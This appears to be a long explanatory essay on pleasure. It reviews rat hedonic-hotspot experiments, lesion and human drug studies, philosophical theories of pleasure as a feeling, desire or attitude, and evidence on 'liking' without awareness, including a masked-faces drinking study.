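Orexin is a chemical messenger involved in hunger and wakefulness. Endocannabinoids are the brain's own cannabis-like chemicals. Muscimol is a drug that reduces the activity of neurons. The orbitofrontal cortex lies behind the forehead, above the eyes, and the insula is a fold of cortex at the side of the brain.

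Another hotspot is in the parabrachial nucleus, a relay for taste signals in the brainstem. Benzodiazepines, the family of sedatives that includes diazepam, increase "liking" when they act there. It is uncertain whether the same is true of humans, because taste signals in primates may reach the forebrain without passing through this relay.

The hotspots in the cortex are the most surprising. *Opioid and orexin hedonic hotspots in rat orbitofrontal cortex and insula* (2017) describes it as unresolved whether activity in the cortex helps cause pleasure or merely registers pleasure that arises elsewhere, then reports that drug injections there increased licking. Drugs can have side effects that the brain's own signals do not, so Morales and Berridge (2026) repeated the mapping without them. They used a virus to make neurons sensitive to light, then switched the neurons on with a laser. Stimulating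 either hotspot doubled licking at sugar, and stimulating the strip between them reduced it.

The rats also worked to turn on the laser, even at sites in the strip where it reduced their licking at sugar. As with the electrodes of the 1950s, how hard an animal works for the stimulation does not reliably show how much pleasure it feels.

Using light, Morales also found a hotspot in the middle-to-back part of the cingulate cortex, which runs along the inner surface of each hemisphere. Parts of the map are still unsettled. In mice, other researchers found that stimulating the front of the insula produced positive reactions and stimulating the back produced disgust, roughly the reverse of the pattern in rats.

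Berridge's laboratory at the University of Michigan has done most of this mapping, so evidence from elsewhere is especially valuable. In *The nucleus accumbens shell regulates hedonic feeding via a rostral hotspot*, a study from Zurich, Marinescu, Kamal and colleagues (2026) report that a hotspot at the front of the accumbens shell in mice regulates hedonic feeding (eating for pleasure rather than from hunger).

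### A hotspot in the olfactory tubercle

The olfactory tubercle, on the underside of the forebrain, adjoins the accumbens and receives signals about smell. In *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, Murata and Berridge (2026) injected 13 rats in the front inner part of the tubercle. On different days, each rat received an opioid, orexin, muscimol or a drug-free fluid. About 25 minutes after each injection, they pumped weak sugar water into the rat's mouth.

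With the opioid, the rats' positive reactions to the sugar averaged 173 percent of each rat's own level after the drug-free fluid. The average was 183 percent with orexin and 198 percent with muscimol. None of the drugs made the rats lick before the sugar arrived, so the drugs seem to have amplified the reaction to a taste rather than simply setting off tongue movements.

Murata and Berridge injected the same drugs one or two millimetres further to the side in 12 other rats, and none of the drugs increased licking. The opioid reduced positive reactions to 61 percent, which may indicate another coldspot, but the evidence is weak. The drop appeared only when they compared the opioid directly with the drug-free fluid. When they compared all four treatments together, chance alone would produce differences that large about one time in five. The difference between the inner and outer sites is much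 clearer.

They also tested whether the opioid activated other hotspots, by comparing Fos in six rats given the drug with Fos in six given the drug-free fluid. Fos was higher in the hotspots of the ventral pallidum and the orbitofrontal cortex. But the comparison covered 22 regions, enough for some differences to appear by chance, and neither increase remained statistically significant after correcting for this.

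About twenty years earlier, Berridge's group had injected an opioid into a few places in the tubercle and seen no change in licking, but those injections were only controls for a study of the accumbens. As the new result shows, an area that appears to have no effect may not have been tested thoroughly.

### Damaging and blocking the hotspots

A brain site that can increase pleasure may not be necessary for ordinary pleasure. For example, damage to the accumbens hotspot, the orbitofrontal cortex or the insula does not reduce rats' normal licking at sugar.

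When researchers destroy the hotspot at the back of the ventral pallidum, rats gape and shake their heads at sugar as if it were bitter, and this can continue for weeks. Experiments with small lesions identified the pallidum as the crucial site. Researchers in the 1960s had attributed the disgust to damage in the lateral hypothalamus, but their larger lesions had usually destroyed part of the pallidum too. Quietening the pallidum's neurons with drugs causes the same disgust for a few hours. When Morales used light to switch off neurons at the back of the pallidum, disgust replaced licking. Switching off neurons at the front made the rats eat less but didn't change how they reacted to sugar.

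Rats with a damaged pallidum react to sugar with disgust. If they had only lost their pleasure in sugar, they should be indifferent to it. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that the pallidum normally suppresses circuits for disgust, and that damage removes this suppression. This would explain why rats that lose the pallidum along with most of the forebrain, but keep the hypothalamus and thalamus, show intense disgust. If a lower cut disconnects these structures too, positive reactions to sugar return. The brainstem can therefore produce these reactions without the pallidum, but the pallidum seems to be necessary when the circuits for disgust are still working.

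There is a similar exception in the accumbens. Temporarily shutting down the back of its medial shell causes disgust, but permanent damage there does not. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that the rest of the brain has time to compensate after permanent damage.

Evidence from people also suggests that much of the cortex is unnecessary for ordinary pleasure. In the mid-twentieth century, surgeons performed thousands of lobotomies, disconnecting or removing much of the prefrontal cortex. As far as anyone could tell, the patients kept most of their capacity for enjoyment, though their judgement suffered. One patient who had lost the orbitofrontal cortex, the front of the insula, the amygdala and other areas told researchers, "I have a strong feeling of happiness". Berridge and Kringelbach also describe a six-year-old boy born with almost no cortex, who smiled when people spoke to him and giggled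 when they played with him. His smiles are weaker evidence of felt pleasure than the patient's words, because a smile may occur without the feeling.

By contrast, Rolls (2025), in *The Orbitofrontal Cortex*, calls that area "the key brain region involved in emotion in humans and other primates". He emphasises how it represents the value of tastes, touches and faces, and learns which other things go with them. The lesions make it hard to believe that all pleasure originates there, but they do not refute his view, since someone could lose much of the ability to learn and compare values and still enjoy a joke.

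### How the accumbens and pallidum hotspots interact

An opioid injection in either the accumbens hotspot or the pallidum hotspot increases activity in the other. To test whether pleasure reactions depend on this interaction, Berridge's group injected an opioid into one hotspot and naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, into the other. With no drug in either place, sugar produced an average of about 21 positive reactions. An opioid in the pallidum raised this to 31, but adding naloxone in the accumbens lowered it to 20. Blocking the pallidum likewise cancelled the effect of an opioid in the accumbens. Stimulating one hotspot apparently can't increase pleasure when opioid receptors in the other are blocked.

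An opioid injected into the accumbens still made the rats eat much more when naloxone blocked the pallidum, although it no longer made them lick more in response to sugar. So a single injection can increase both "wanting" and "liking", but apparently by partly different routes.

### One centre, one chemical or one system?

People sometimes summarise these findings by saying that the brain has no single pleasure centre, pleasure chemical or pleasure system. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

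Strong evidence suggests that the brain has no single pleasure centre. Stimulation increases "liking" at several widely separated sites, and most of them can be destroyed without abolishing ordinary reactions to sugar. Even the pallidum is unnecessary for these reactions under some conditions.

Pleasure also probably doesn't depend on a single chemical. Orexin, endocannabinoids and opioids all increase "liking" in the accumbens, and the effect of each depends on where it acts. *Orexin in rostral hotspot of nucleus accumbens enhances sucrose* (Castro, Terry and Berridge, 2016) found that orexin increased "liking" only toward the front of the medial shell. *Opioid hedonic hotspot in nucleus accumbens shell* (Castro and Berridge, 2014) tested drugs for three types of opioid receptor, and all three increased "liking" in the hotspot and reduced it toward the back. One of the drugs activates kappa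 receptors, which has unpleasant effects in many other parts of the brain.

Opioids may still have a special role. Mitchell, Berridge and Mahler (2018), in *Endocannabinoid-Enhanced "Liking" in Nucleus Accumbens Shell Hedonic Hotspot Requires Endogenous Opioid Signals*, found that an endocannabinoid no longer increased "liking" when they added naloxone to the injection. Naloxone alone did not change how the rats reacted to sugar. In this part of the brain, natural opioids seem to be necessary for a boost in pleasure but not for the ordinary pleasure of sugar.

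Opioids affect human pleasure too, though less dramatically. In 2016 Marie Eikemo and colleagues reported that morphine made the sweetest of several sugar drinks more pleasant to volunteers, while naltrexone, an opioid blocker, made it less pleasant. In 2020 Sebastian Korb and colleagues gave 131 volunteers a placebo, naltrexone or a dopamine blocker, and then offered them food and gentle touch. Both drugs reduced the effort people made to get food, but only naltrexone weakened their positive facial reactions to rewards they liked. This experiment resembles the taste reactivity test, and it supports the separation between wanting and liking found in rats. However, neither drug changed how much people said they liked the rewards.

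Enjoying music may also involve opioids. In 2025 Vesa Putkinen and colleagues scanned people using a radioactive tracer that attaches to mu-opioid receptors. When people heard music they enjoyed, more of the tracer attached in several regions, including the orbitofrontal cortex. This is hard to interpret because the brain's own opioids compete with the tracer for these receptors, so when the brain releases them, less of the tracer should normally attach.

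The claim that there is no single pleasure *system* is much more doubtful, because one system can include several sites and chemicals. The accumbens and pallidum hotspots behave like parts of one system, since neither can increase "liking" if the other is blocked.

Brain imaging suggests that this system may serve many kinds of pleasure. Berridge and Kringelbach cite studies in which food, sex, drugs, music, art, and friends and loved ones activate overlapping areas. These include the orbitofrontal cortex, the insula and the cingulate cortex, and often the accumbens, the ventral pallidum and the amygdala. Activity in one part of the orbitofrontal cortex tracks pleasantness particularly closely. It declines as people eat their fill of a food and enjoy it less, even though the food has not changed. The same area responds to orgasm, drugs and music.

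When different pleasures activate the same areas in a brain scan, this is weaker evidence of a common source than it seems, because pleasant things also attract attention, bring back memories and make people want more. Any of these effects could produce the overlap. One point in a typical brain image also covers hundreds of thousands of neurons, so two pleasures could activate different cells and look identical.

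Finer analysis has found both shared and separate brain activity for different pleasures. In 2014 Junichi Chikazoe and colleagues compared detailed patterns of brain activity as people looked at pictures and tasted drinks. Patterns in the orbitofrontal cortex reflected pleasantness similarly for both, while patterns in other areas reflected the pleasantness of only pictures or only tastes. Pleasures also differed in Korb's experiment, where the drugs reduced people's effort for food but not for touch.

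The best test would be to change a hotspot and see whether several different pleasures change together. The rat experiments come closest, but they have measured little besides reactions to taste. One hint of a broader effect is that rats came to prefer a place where they had received opioids in the accumbens hotspot, but not one where they had received them elsewhere in the medial shell. Such injections would be unethical in healthy people, so the idea that a hotspot for sugar is also involved in the pleasure of music or friendship still depends mainly on the overlap in brain scans. That overlap makes one partly shared system more likely than a separate system for each pleasure, but it doesn't show how much of the system is specific to each pleasure.

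## Is pleasure a feeling, a desire or an attitude?

Even if researchers showed that one brain system produces the pleasures of sugar, music and friendship, they would know how these pleasures arise but could still ask why all three count as pleasures. Most people enjoy the smell of baking bread, and we can also ask what makes that experience a pleasure and not just the perception of a smell.

Philosophers have given three main kinds of answer.

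- On a felt-quality theory, smelling the bread is a pleasure because of how it feels.
- On a motivational theory, it is a pleasure because the person smelling the bread wants to be smelling it.
- On Fred Feldman's attitudinal theory, it is a pleasure because the person is glad to be smelling it, and this gladness is a special attitude that is neither a feeling nor a desire.

The choice affects theories of well-being. *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire* (Heathwood, 2006) defends a motivational theory. Heathwood points out that if he is right about pleasure in general, one form of hedonism is a version of the desire theory.

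### Pleasure as a feeling

The simple picture is a felt-quality theory. The main objection to it is still Sidgwick's, that pleasures seem to share no felt quality, which philosophers call the heterogeneity problem. Feldman illustrates it with two examples. Lying on a quiet beach feels warm, dry and drowsy, while drinking a cold beer on a hot day feels cool, wet and bracing. If a common feeling makes both of them pleasant, we should be able to say what it is.

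Aaron Smuts answers that all pleasures share one simple feature, that they feel good. He does not think anyone can analyse this much further. Sizer (2013), in *The Two Facets of Pleasure*, finds this answer frustrating, because the puzzle was what so many different things that feel good have in common. But Sizer allows that an account of the feeling may not be able to go any further.

Shelly Kagan compares pleasantness to loudness. A symphony, falling rain and a bird's song sound very different, yet anyone can rank them by volume, so perhaps people can rank hikes and books by pleasantness in the same way. Bramble (2011), in *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure*, objects that a tune turned down to nothing can no longer be heard, whereas someone who gets bored sitting in the park is still sitting there after the pleasure has gone. Warmth might be a better comparison, since a touch that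 feels neither warm nor cold can still be felt.

Bramble thinks there is one distinctive feeling of pleasure. It comes in tiny amounts scattered throughout an experience, rather than as a separate sensation alongside the taste of a peach. Most of these amounts are too faint to notice individually, so eating a peach and listening to Bach can both contain the feeling without seeming alike. He suggests that an orgasm gives some idea of what the feeling is like in a large dose.

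People sometimes miss things in their own experience, which makes it less suspicious for a theory to rely on a feeling that they can't pick out. Bramble borrows two examples. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, stuck with the dishes, sincerely looks for anger in himself and finds none, although his wife can see it in his face. Daniel Haybron describes getting so used to a refrigerator's whine that you stop noticing it. When it falls silent, you discover that you have a headache and that the noise had been bothering you all along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a reason to expect mistakes about pleasure in particular. Demanding mental tasks reduce some of the brain's resting activity, which may include its record of how one feels, so looking hard for a pleasure could make it harder to find.

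This weakens the heterogeneity problem, because failing to find a common feeling is poor evidence that there isn't one. But it gives no positive reason to believe there is one. Labukt (2012), in *Hedonic tone and the heterogeneity of pleasure*, argues more cautiously that neither introspection nor science clearly shows that pleasures lack a common quality. If they do lack one, he argues, there are several pleasant feelings. But we would then need to explain why only those feelings count as pleasant, and an obvious candidate is that people want to have them.

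### Pleasure as a desire

Motivational theorists hold that the pleasures of bread, beer and sunshine need not feel alike, because what they share is the person's desire to be having them. This also explains why pleasure has an opposite, since wanting a sensation is the opposite of wanting not to have it. It is hard to see how two feelings could be opposites merely because of how they feel. Middle C on a piano and F sharp on a banjo, for example, sound different but are not opposites.

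"Wanting to be having the experience" is too loose, and Heathwood tightens it with a series of examples. Someone who cleans a cut with alcohol may want to feel the sting because it shows that the alcohol is working. The sting is not a pleasure, so the desire has to be intrinsic, meaning that the person wants the sensation for its own sake and not as a means to something else or a sign of it.

The desire must also occur at the same time as the sensation. A man who loved a sugary cereal as a boy longs to taste it again, buys a box and finds it sickly. He wanted the taste for its own sake, but only until he got it. The desire must also be for the particular sensation the person is having, not just for some sensation of that kind. Otherwise, someone who longed to smell roses while smelling them without noticing would count as enjoying the smell.

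The resulting definition is this:

A sensation is a sensory pleasure at a given time if and only if the person having it desires at that time, intrinsically and of that very sensation, that it be occurring then.

In the broad sense used here, to desire a thing is to favour it or, in Heathwood's phrase, to give it a mental "thumbs up". People can favour things in the past, present or future, whether or not they already have them.

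Critics have looked for sensations that someone wants for their own sake but does not enjoy. Feldman imagines a scientist who makes himself dizzy for his research, gradually loses interest in the research, and keeps spinning because he has come to want the dizziness itself, although it is still not pleasant. Heathwood doubts that this is possible, because a scientist who favours the feeling itself must be attracted to it, and so must like it and find it pleasant. Readers who can't believe that anyone would find dizziness pleasant may be like someone who hates vindaloo and concludes that nobody could enjoy it.

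L. W. Sumner gives the example of pins and needles, which a person might want to feel because the sensation is interesting. Heathwood replies that "because it is interesting" gives a further reason for the desire, so the desire is not intrinsic. But people who want a massage may say they want it because it is pleasant, which also sounds like a further reason. Heathwood's test would then imply that nobody wants a pleasant sensation for its own sake.

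Heathwood answers that this reason is circular. On his theory, wanting a beer because it will taste pleasant means wanting it because one will want the taste while having it. He admits that the theory has a drawback. Most people would say that they want the feeling of a massage, while it is going on, because it is pleasant, whereas on his theory it is pleasant because they want it. He accepts this drawback because the theory unifies sensory pleasures. He also finds it less absurd than it sounds, since he doubts that the taste of her peach would be pleasant to Zoe if she did not want to be tasting it.

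### Wanting what one already has

The philosopher Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, objects that desires are always directed beyond what a person has, at the future, the past or some imagined situation. If so, it is unclear what wanting a taste already in one's mouth could mean. Saying that the desire is for the taste to continue doesn't help, because people are often pleased to finish a tedious chore but rarely want it to go on or to start another.

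Heathwood's example of a miser helps with the first difficulty. The miser's dirty car is out in the rain, and a neighbour guesses that he would prefer it to be in the garage. The miser replies that he wants it right where it is, because he sees a chance of a free wash. People can clearly favour what they already have, as he does, which is all the theory needs. One could object that he really wants to *leave* the car there for the next half hour, which is a desire about the future, but this disagreement is largely about whether "desire" is the best word for favouring what one already has.

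The chore example is a good objection to an older version of the theory, held roughly by Richard Brandt, which says that an experience is pleasant if it makes the person want it to continue. Heathwood also rejects this version, because someone walking past a garden can enjoy the scent of the flowers without wanting to linger at all. His own definition requires only a desire about the present moment.

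However, that definition covers only sensations, and the satisfaction of finishing a chore may not involve any. In *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure*, Pallies and Dietz describe a broader version of his theory, on which a person gets pleasure from something if they want it to be the case for its own sake and believe that it is. Someone who has just filed a tax return wants it to be finished and believes that it is, so they are pleased. This explanation is a little awkward because most people want to file a tax return to avoid a fine, so the theorist has to find something they want for its own sake, perhaps to be free of the task.

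There is also some evidence against the broader theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, studies of self-rated happiness find that how good people feel is independent of whether they believe they have achieved their goals. If so, people can believe they have what they want and feel no better for it. This evidence is only suggestive, because they may have stopped wanting some of those things or may never have wanted them for their own sake.

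Carruthers also thinks that motivational theorists are wrong to explain pleasure in terms of desire, and that desire must instead be explained in terms of pleasure. Whether he is right depends on what a desire is.

### The theory and the dopamine experiments

Experiments on dopamine look like a more direct test. The motivational theory implies that people and animals desire every pleasant sensation while they are having it. Rats without dopamine seem to be an exception. Aydede (2023), in *Pain and Pleasure*, describes them as seeming to lack a desire for food while clearly liking the taste. The argument against the theory would run as follows:

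1. Sugar tastes pleasant to a rat without dopamine.
2. The rat does not desire the taste while it is tasting it.
3. So a sensation can be pleasant without its subject desiring it.

The rats' licking at sugar supports premise 1, provided that "liking" in a rat goes with real pleasure. But the experiment does not establish premise 2. The rats apparently had no desire to get food, but the theory requires only that they favour the taste already on their tongues. If the licking is evidence of anything here, it suggests that they do. Premise 2 follows only if "desire" means incentive salience.

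The theory also implies that any sensation a person desires in the right way is pleasant. The patients with electrodes in their brains seem to be a counterexample, since someone who presses a button over and over surely wants something. But the patient who kept pressing for an orgasm that never came wanted what the next press might bring. If he also wanted the sensation he was already having, it was probably as a step towards something better, so his desire was not the intrinsic, present desire that Heathwood's definition requires.

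A better counterexample would be a desire that is both present and intrinsic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who scratches an itch and intensely wants to go on having that experience, but gets no pleasure from it. Heathwood could say that this person wants the scratching only for the relief it brings. But some people may feel driven to scratch without expecting relief. Heathwood needs a further restriction to exclude these cases, and he adds one in his later work. Pallies and Dietz note that he counts only desires in a "genuine-attraction sense", which means that the thing desired must truly appeal to the person. Someone can be driven to scratch without finding it appealing.

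### Is "liking" itself the desire?

Restricting desire to genuine attraction protects the theory from the experiments, but it may also make the theory untestable. If a drug made people crave a taste while they were tasting it, without enjoying it, Heathwood could say that they were not genuinely attracted to it. If another drug removed people's urge to pursue anything but left their enjoyment intact, he could say that they were still attracted to whatever they enjoyed. If enjoyment is the only evidence of attraction, no result could count against the theory.

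"Attraction" then looks like another name for liking, or for the process that Berridge calls "liking". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar objection. A theorist who restricts the relevant desires enough to exclude every counterexample will probably have to define them partly in terms of pleasure, and then the theory no longer explains pleasure in terms of something else.

Heathwood presents his theory as a claim about what pleasure is, not as a prediction. He contrasts it with claims about what moves people, which experiments should test. A definition can be correct even if no experiment could test it. But Heathwood's is meant to explain pleasure in terms of desire, so it is informative only if we can understand desire independently of pleasure.

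The experiments are relevant to Heathwood's view because he assumes that a person can have the same attitude to the beer they are drinking and to a beer in a pub across town. Enjoying something would then involve the same kind of state as favouring it from a distance. In rats, however, pursuing absent rewards depends on dopamine, while the hedonic hotspots amplify the reaction to a taste in the mouth. That is roughly what one would expect if enjoying something and favouring it from a distance were different kinds of state.

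This is not a refutation. One attitude could have different causes depending on whether its object is present, just as a person can believe there is a fire because they see it or because they hear an alarm. Pursuit is also a poor measure of favouring, since people favour many things they feel no urge to pursue, such as a visit to the dentist. Still, the assumption that there is only one attitude now needs a defence.

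Pallies and Dietz raise a different problem by asking whether attraction feels like anything. Suppose it does not. Amy spends a wonderful day at an amusement park, and Twin Amy has exactly the same experiences but is not attracted to any of them. On the motivational theory, Twin Amy's day contained no pleasure. If she was averse to everything that attracted Amy, her day was miserable, even though it felt exactly like Amy's. Pallies and Dietz find this unintelligible, and it is hard to disagree.

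If attraction does have a characteristic feel, every pleasure comes with that feeling, or with one of a few such feelings, and the heterogeneity problem is as serious for motivational theories as for felt-quality theories. A motivational theorist can accept this, since the problem may not be very serious for either kind of theory. But the heterogeneity problem was the main reason to prefer a motivational theory.

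The dilemma also makes it risky to identify attraction with "liking", because "liking" need not be conscious. Anyone who says that "liking" makes an experience pleasant must either accept that two people could feel exactly the same and differ in pleasure, or count only the "liking" that people feel.

### Pleasure as an attitude of its own

Feldman avoids the problems about desire by leaving it out of his account of pleasure. He takes pleasure to be an attitude towards a state of affairs, as belief is, and thinks it need not involve any feeling. He does not define this attitude, but he describes it as welcoming something or being glad that it is happening. A sensory pleasure is a sensation that someone is glad to be having. People often want such a sensation to continue, but Feldman does not require this, so his view can explain how someone is pleased to have finished a chore. The dopamine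 experiments do not threaten his view either, because a rat could be glad of the sugar in its mouth without having any urge to get more, and a patient could crave stimulation without being glad of it.

Feldman holds that someone who is pleased about a state of affairs must be able to conceive of it, even if they can't put it into words. He says his dog Pippin wags her tail because she is pleased that they are about to take a ride in the truck. This requirement is a difficulty for his view because a newborn that enjoys sugar would have to be able to conceive of something like the fact that it is tasting something sweet, which seems a lot to expect.

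Feldman could reply that a licking reaction is not enough for pleasure. This is plausible for rats with a disconnected forebrain, which also lick at sugar, but few parents would accept it about a baby. He could instead allow the attitude to be simpler. Sizer, who thinks we have as much reason to attribute pleasure to mice as to Pippin, suggests that the attitude might be less like "I am glad that *x*" and more like "yay, *x*!"

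"Liking" in rats has some features of such an attitude. It can be positive or negative, and it can reverse while the stimulus stays the same, as when rats short of salt lick at brine that used to make them gape. It also seems to be directed at something. Opioids in a hotspot make rats lick more when they taste sugar but don't make them lick before the sugar arrives, although this may only mean that a taste is needed to trigger licking. None of this shows that rats have thoughts about their tasting. But Sizer points out that if the attitude requires no thought, it is hard to distinguish from the bare sense that something feels good, which is what pleasure is in Smuts's theory.

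Treating pleasure as an attitude towards a fact causes trouble even in adults. In an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she might enjoy riding with someone without enjoying the reflection that she was riding with them. On Feldman's theory, both pleasures seem to be the same attitude to the same fact, so it is unclear how she could have one without the other. A natural solution is that people enjoy activities, and that riding and reflecting on the ride are different activities. This also fits babies, who can enjoy suckling without thinking about it.

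Pleasure differs from belief in other ways. Depression suppresses pleasure in general, and antidepressants can restore it, whereas no illness suppresses all of a person's beliefs while leaving their other attitudes intact. Pleasure can also become attached to the wrong thing. People who are shown a smiling face without noticing it, and are then offered a drink, can come to like the drink more. The brain apparently produces a good feeling first and then assigns it to something. If so, pleasure may not be about anything in itself, which would also explain how someone can be in a good mood about nothing in particular.

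Bramble objects to both Feldman and Heathwood that the whine of the refrigerator was unpleasant before anyone noticed it, yet nobody can dislike an experience, or want it to stop, while entirely unaware of it. Either of them could answer that the unnoticed noise was not itself unpleasant and only caused a headache and a bad mood, which the person did dislike. Introspection seems unlikely to settle this, because the person did not notice the noise at the time.

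Aydede (2017), in *A Contemporary Account of Sensory Pleasure*, combines elements of all three kinds of theory. He thinks that people feel pleasantness as a modification of a sensation, not as a separate sensation, so it cannot occur alone, just as there can be no limp without walking. Pleasantness also involves favouring what one is sensing, which, unlike an ordinary desire for some outcome, requires no concepts. On this account, newborns and rats could enjoy sugar, and their enjoyment could survive the loss of any urge to pursue it. The account covers only sensory pleasure, so the pleasure of finishing a tax return would need a separate explanation.

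### Which theories the experiments constrain

The experiments count most strongly against theories that define pleasure by pursuit, since rats worked for laser stimulation even where it reduced their licking at sugar. They also count against theories on which an experience is pleasant because it disposes the animal to prolong it. A rat that licks at sugar but will not eat even when starving would probably do nothing to keep the sugar coming, although nobody seems to have tested exactly that.

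The experiments also count against the crudest felt-quality theory, on which pleasantness is a fixed part of a sensation such as sweetness or saltiness. A rat's reaction to brine can reverse when the rat becomes short of salt, though the brine presumably still tastes salty. Berridge, quoted by Aydede, calls pleasantness a "gloss" that the brain adds to a sensation. The experiments don't show whether this gloss is Bramble's distinctive feeling, Heathwood's attraction or an undemanding version of Feldman's attitude, because a rat would lick in the same way in each case.

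Finding a common mechanism for all pleasures would not decide between these three views either. A single system could produce feelings that differ from one pleasure to the next, or it could produce one attitude with no particular feel. Finding one would make a common feeling somewhat more likely, but we would still have to ask people whether they felt it.

Philosophers tend to sort pleasures into three kinds: pleasant sensations, such as the feeling of a massage; enjoyment of activities; and being pleased that something is so, such as that one's team has won. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that if pleasure turns out to be more than one thing, it will not divide into these kinds, but more likely into "wanting" and "liking". Mood disorders and their treatments do not affect the three kinds separately. Depression, for example, does not take away the pleasure of a hot bath while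 sparing the pleasure of good news.

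## Pleasure reactions without awareness

If pleasure does divide into "wanting" and "liking", most people would call only "liking" pleasure. But Berridge thinks people can have "liking" reactions without feeling anything, just as they can perceive or remember things without being aware of it. This matters to hedonists because it is hard to see how a state that doesn't affect how a life feels could make that life go better.

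Evidence for pleasure reactions without awareness comes from newborns and rats that lack most of a working forebrain, and from students who drank more of a fruit drink after smiling faces were flashed too briefly for them to see.

### Sweet tastes without a forebrain

In *Taste-acceptance and taste-aversion reflected by behavioral manifestations in man and animals*, Steiner (1997) describes giving tastes to healthy newborns three to ten hours after birth, before their first feed. Their faces reacted to each taste much as adults' faces did. He also had rare chances to test newborns with anencephaly, in which most of the forebrain never forms, or hydranencephaly, in which fluid takes the place of most of the cortex. These infants made the same expressions. Steiner concluded that the brainstem controls these expressions, which he called a reflex.

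A reflex can occur without feeling, but these infants' reactions show only that the expressions don't require a cortex. To conclude that the infants felt nothing, one must also assume that feeling requires a cortex. Merker (2007) rejects that assumption, arguing that brainstem mechanisms are an integral part of consciousness and that children born without a cortex are conscious.

Some children with hydranencephaly live for decades, so their families have time to get to know them. Aleman and Merker (2014), in *Consciousness without cortex*, surveyed 108 caregivers through an online support group. About 90 people answered each question, of whom 89 percent said their child smiled, 96 percent said the child felt pain, and 91 percent said the child knew the immediate family. When asked about the child's general mood, 58 of 98 caregivers chose "happy" and 13 chose "irritable".

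Parents who volunteer for a survey like this may see more feeling in a smile than a stranger would. But they did not credit their children with every ability, since most said their child did not understand speech, and 87 percent had never seen the child peer around an obstacle to look at something. Their answers cannot prove that the children feel pleasure, but they make it risky to treat these children as examples of "liking" without feeling.

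Decerebrate rats are more convincing examples. They still lick at sugar after a surgeon has disconnected the forebrain from the brainstem. Grill and Norgren (1978), in *Chronically decerebrate rats demonstrate satiation but not bait shyness*, found that these rats, when hungry, accepted a taste that they had rejected when full. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which hunger did not make such rats lick more at sugar. Berridge adds that benzodiazepines increase decerebrate rats' positive reactions to sweetness, so a drug can strengthen the reaction even when only the brainstem produces it.

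The rats' other behaviour gives little sign of awareness. *Neurological tests and behavioral deficits in chronic thalamic and chronic decerebrate rats* (1978), by the same researchers, reports that ten decerebrate rats did nothing spontaneously except groom, although they would run, jump or climb if someone pinched their tails. Ten others, which had kept the thalamus, moved like normal rats in many ways but reacted to tastes only with rejection. The decerebrate rats, which still licked, were the less active group, so licking alone is a poor sign of awareness.

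If a brainstem can support consciousness, perhaps even a decerebrate rat feels something. But Aleman and Merker think brainstem consciousness is most likely where the brainstem has matured without ever receiving signals from a cortex, as in hydranencephaly, whereas the rats' brainstems received those signals until surgery cut the connections.

### Unseen faces and a fruit drink

Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005), in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, looked for a similar reaction in people who, unlike rats and newborns, could say what they felt. In their first study, 39 undergraduates rated how thirsty they were and then sorted faces on a screen into male and female. Each face had a neutral expression and stayed on the screen for 400 milliseconds, masking another face that had appeared for 16 milliseconds immediately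 before it.

In the first eight trials the hidden faces were all neutral. In the next eight they were all happy, all angry or all neutral, depending on the participant. After each set, participants rated their mood and received a jug of lemon-lime Kool-Aid, though some got the drink before the rating. They poured and drank as much as they wanted, unaware that the experimenters were weighing it.

The hidden faces had no reliable effect on people who were not thirsty. For someone one standard deviation thirstier than average, the estimates were:

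| | After angry faces | After neutral faces | After happy faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount poured | 37 ml | 58 ml | 79 ml |
| Amount drunk | 12 ml | 29 ml | 46 ml |
| Mood (−5 to +5) | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

Thirsty people drank nearly four times as much after happy faces as after angry ones, but they did not report feeling any better. Their mood was slightly lower, though chance could easily explain that. The figures are less precise than they look because they come from a line fitted to all 39 people, few of whom can have been that thirsty. The analysis also assumed that the steps from angry to neutral to happy were equal.

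In the second study, 29 students saw hidden happy or angry faces and took a single sip. Thirsty participants then wanted about half a cup more after happy faces, but only a sip or two more after angry ones. People who rated the drink straight away would pay 37 cents for a can after happy faces and 19 cents after angry ones. A questionnaire covering 20 moods and feelings found no reliable difference.

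To check that the faces were invisible, the experimenters flashed them again and asked participants to pick each one from a pair. Participants were right 51.6 percent of the time in the first study and 54 percent in the second, neither significantly better than guessing.

The lack of any change in mood is harder to interpret than the change in drinking, because small studies easily miss small differences. Winkielman and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that people should have noticed a reaction strong enough to change how much they drank. The second study also found no effect on price in people who had just reported an unchanged mood. Those who filled in the mood questionnaire first showed no difference in the price they would pay (33 and 34 cents), so the effect had either faded by then or never occurred in them.

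The faces might also have worked by bringing to mind the idea of something good or bad, without any emotional reaction. Winkielman and colleagues reply that this should have changed people's ratings of how delicious the drink was, but the ratings did not change. They add that thirst strengthened the effect while hunger made no difference, which fits a process linked to the value of a drink. These are fair points, but they again depend partly on finding no difference in a small group.

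The evidence on how well the result would replicate is also mixed. In both studies, the procedure was later repeated with faces of the opposite expression, and neither repeat showed a significant effect. Participants may have become used to the faces, or the effect of the first expression may have been hard to override. In the second study, the effects were again clearest in thirsty people, but the test of whether thirst changed the effect on price fell just short of statistical significance. Other laboratories have since found that hidden emotional faces can influence various judgements and decisions, which supports the general idea. A direct repeat of the drinking experiment with several hundred people would be better evidence.

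### Did the faces affect "liking" or "wanting"?

Berridge and Winkielman (2003), in *What is an unconscious emotion*, presented this kind of result as evidence of unconscious "liking", but two decades later Robinson and Berridge cited the 2005 study as an example of unconscious "wanting". The 2005 paper uses the term "incentive value", which covers both an emotional response and a motivation to approach.

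The measurements fit "wanting" better, because pouring, drinking, offering a price and asking for more are all forms of pursuit. Ratings of how delicious the drink was, the measure closest to enjoyment, did not change in either study. In the first study, people rated the taste after drinking as much as they liked, which might have hidden a difference, but in the second they rated it after one sip. Summaries can obscure which ratings changed. In *"Wanting," "Liking," and Their Relation to Consciousness*, Anselme and Robinson (2015) write that thirsty participants rated the drink higher after a happy face, but don't mention that the ratings that rose were of price and how much more they wanted.

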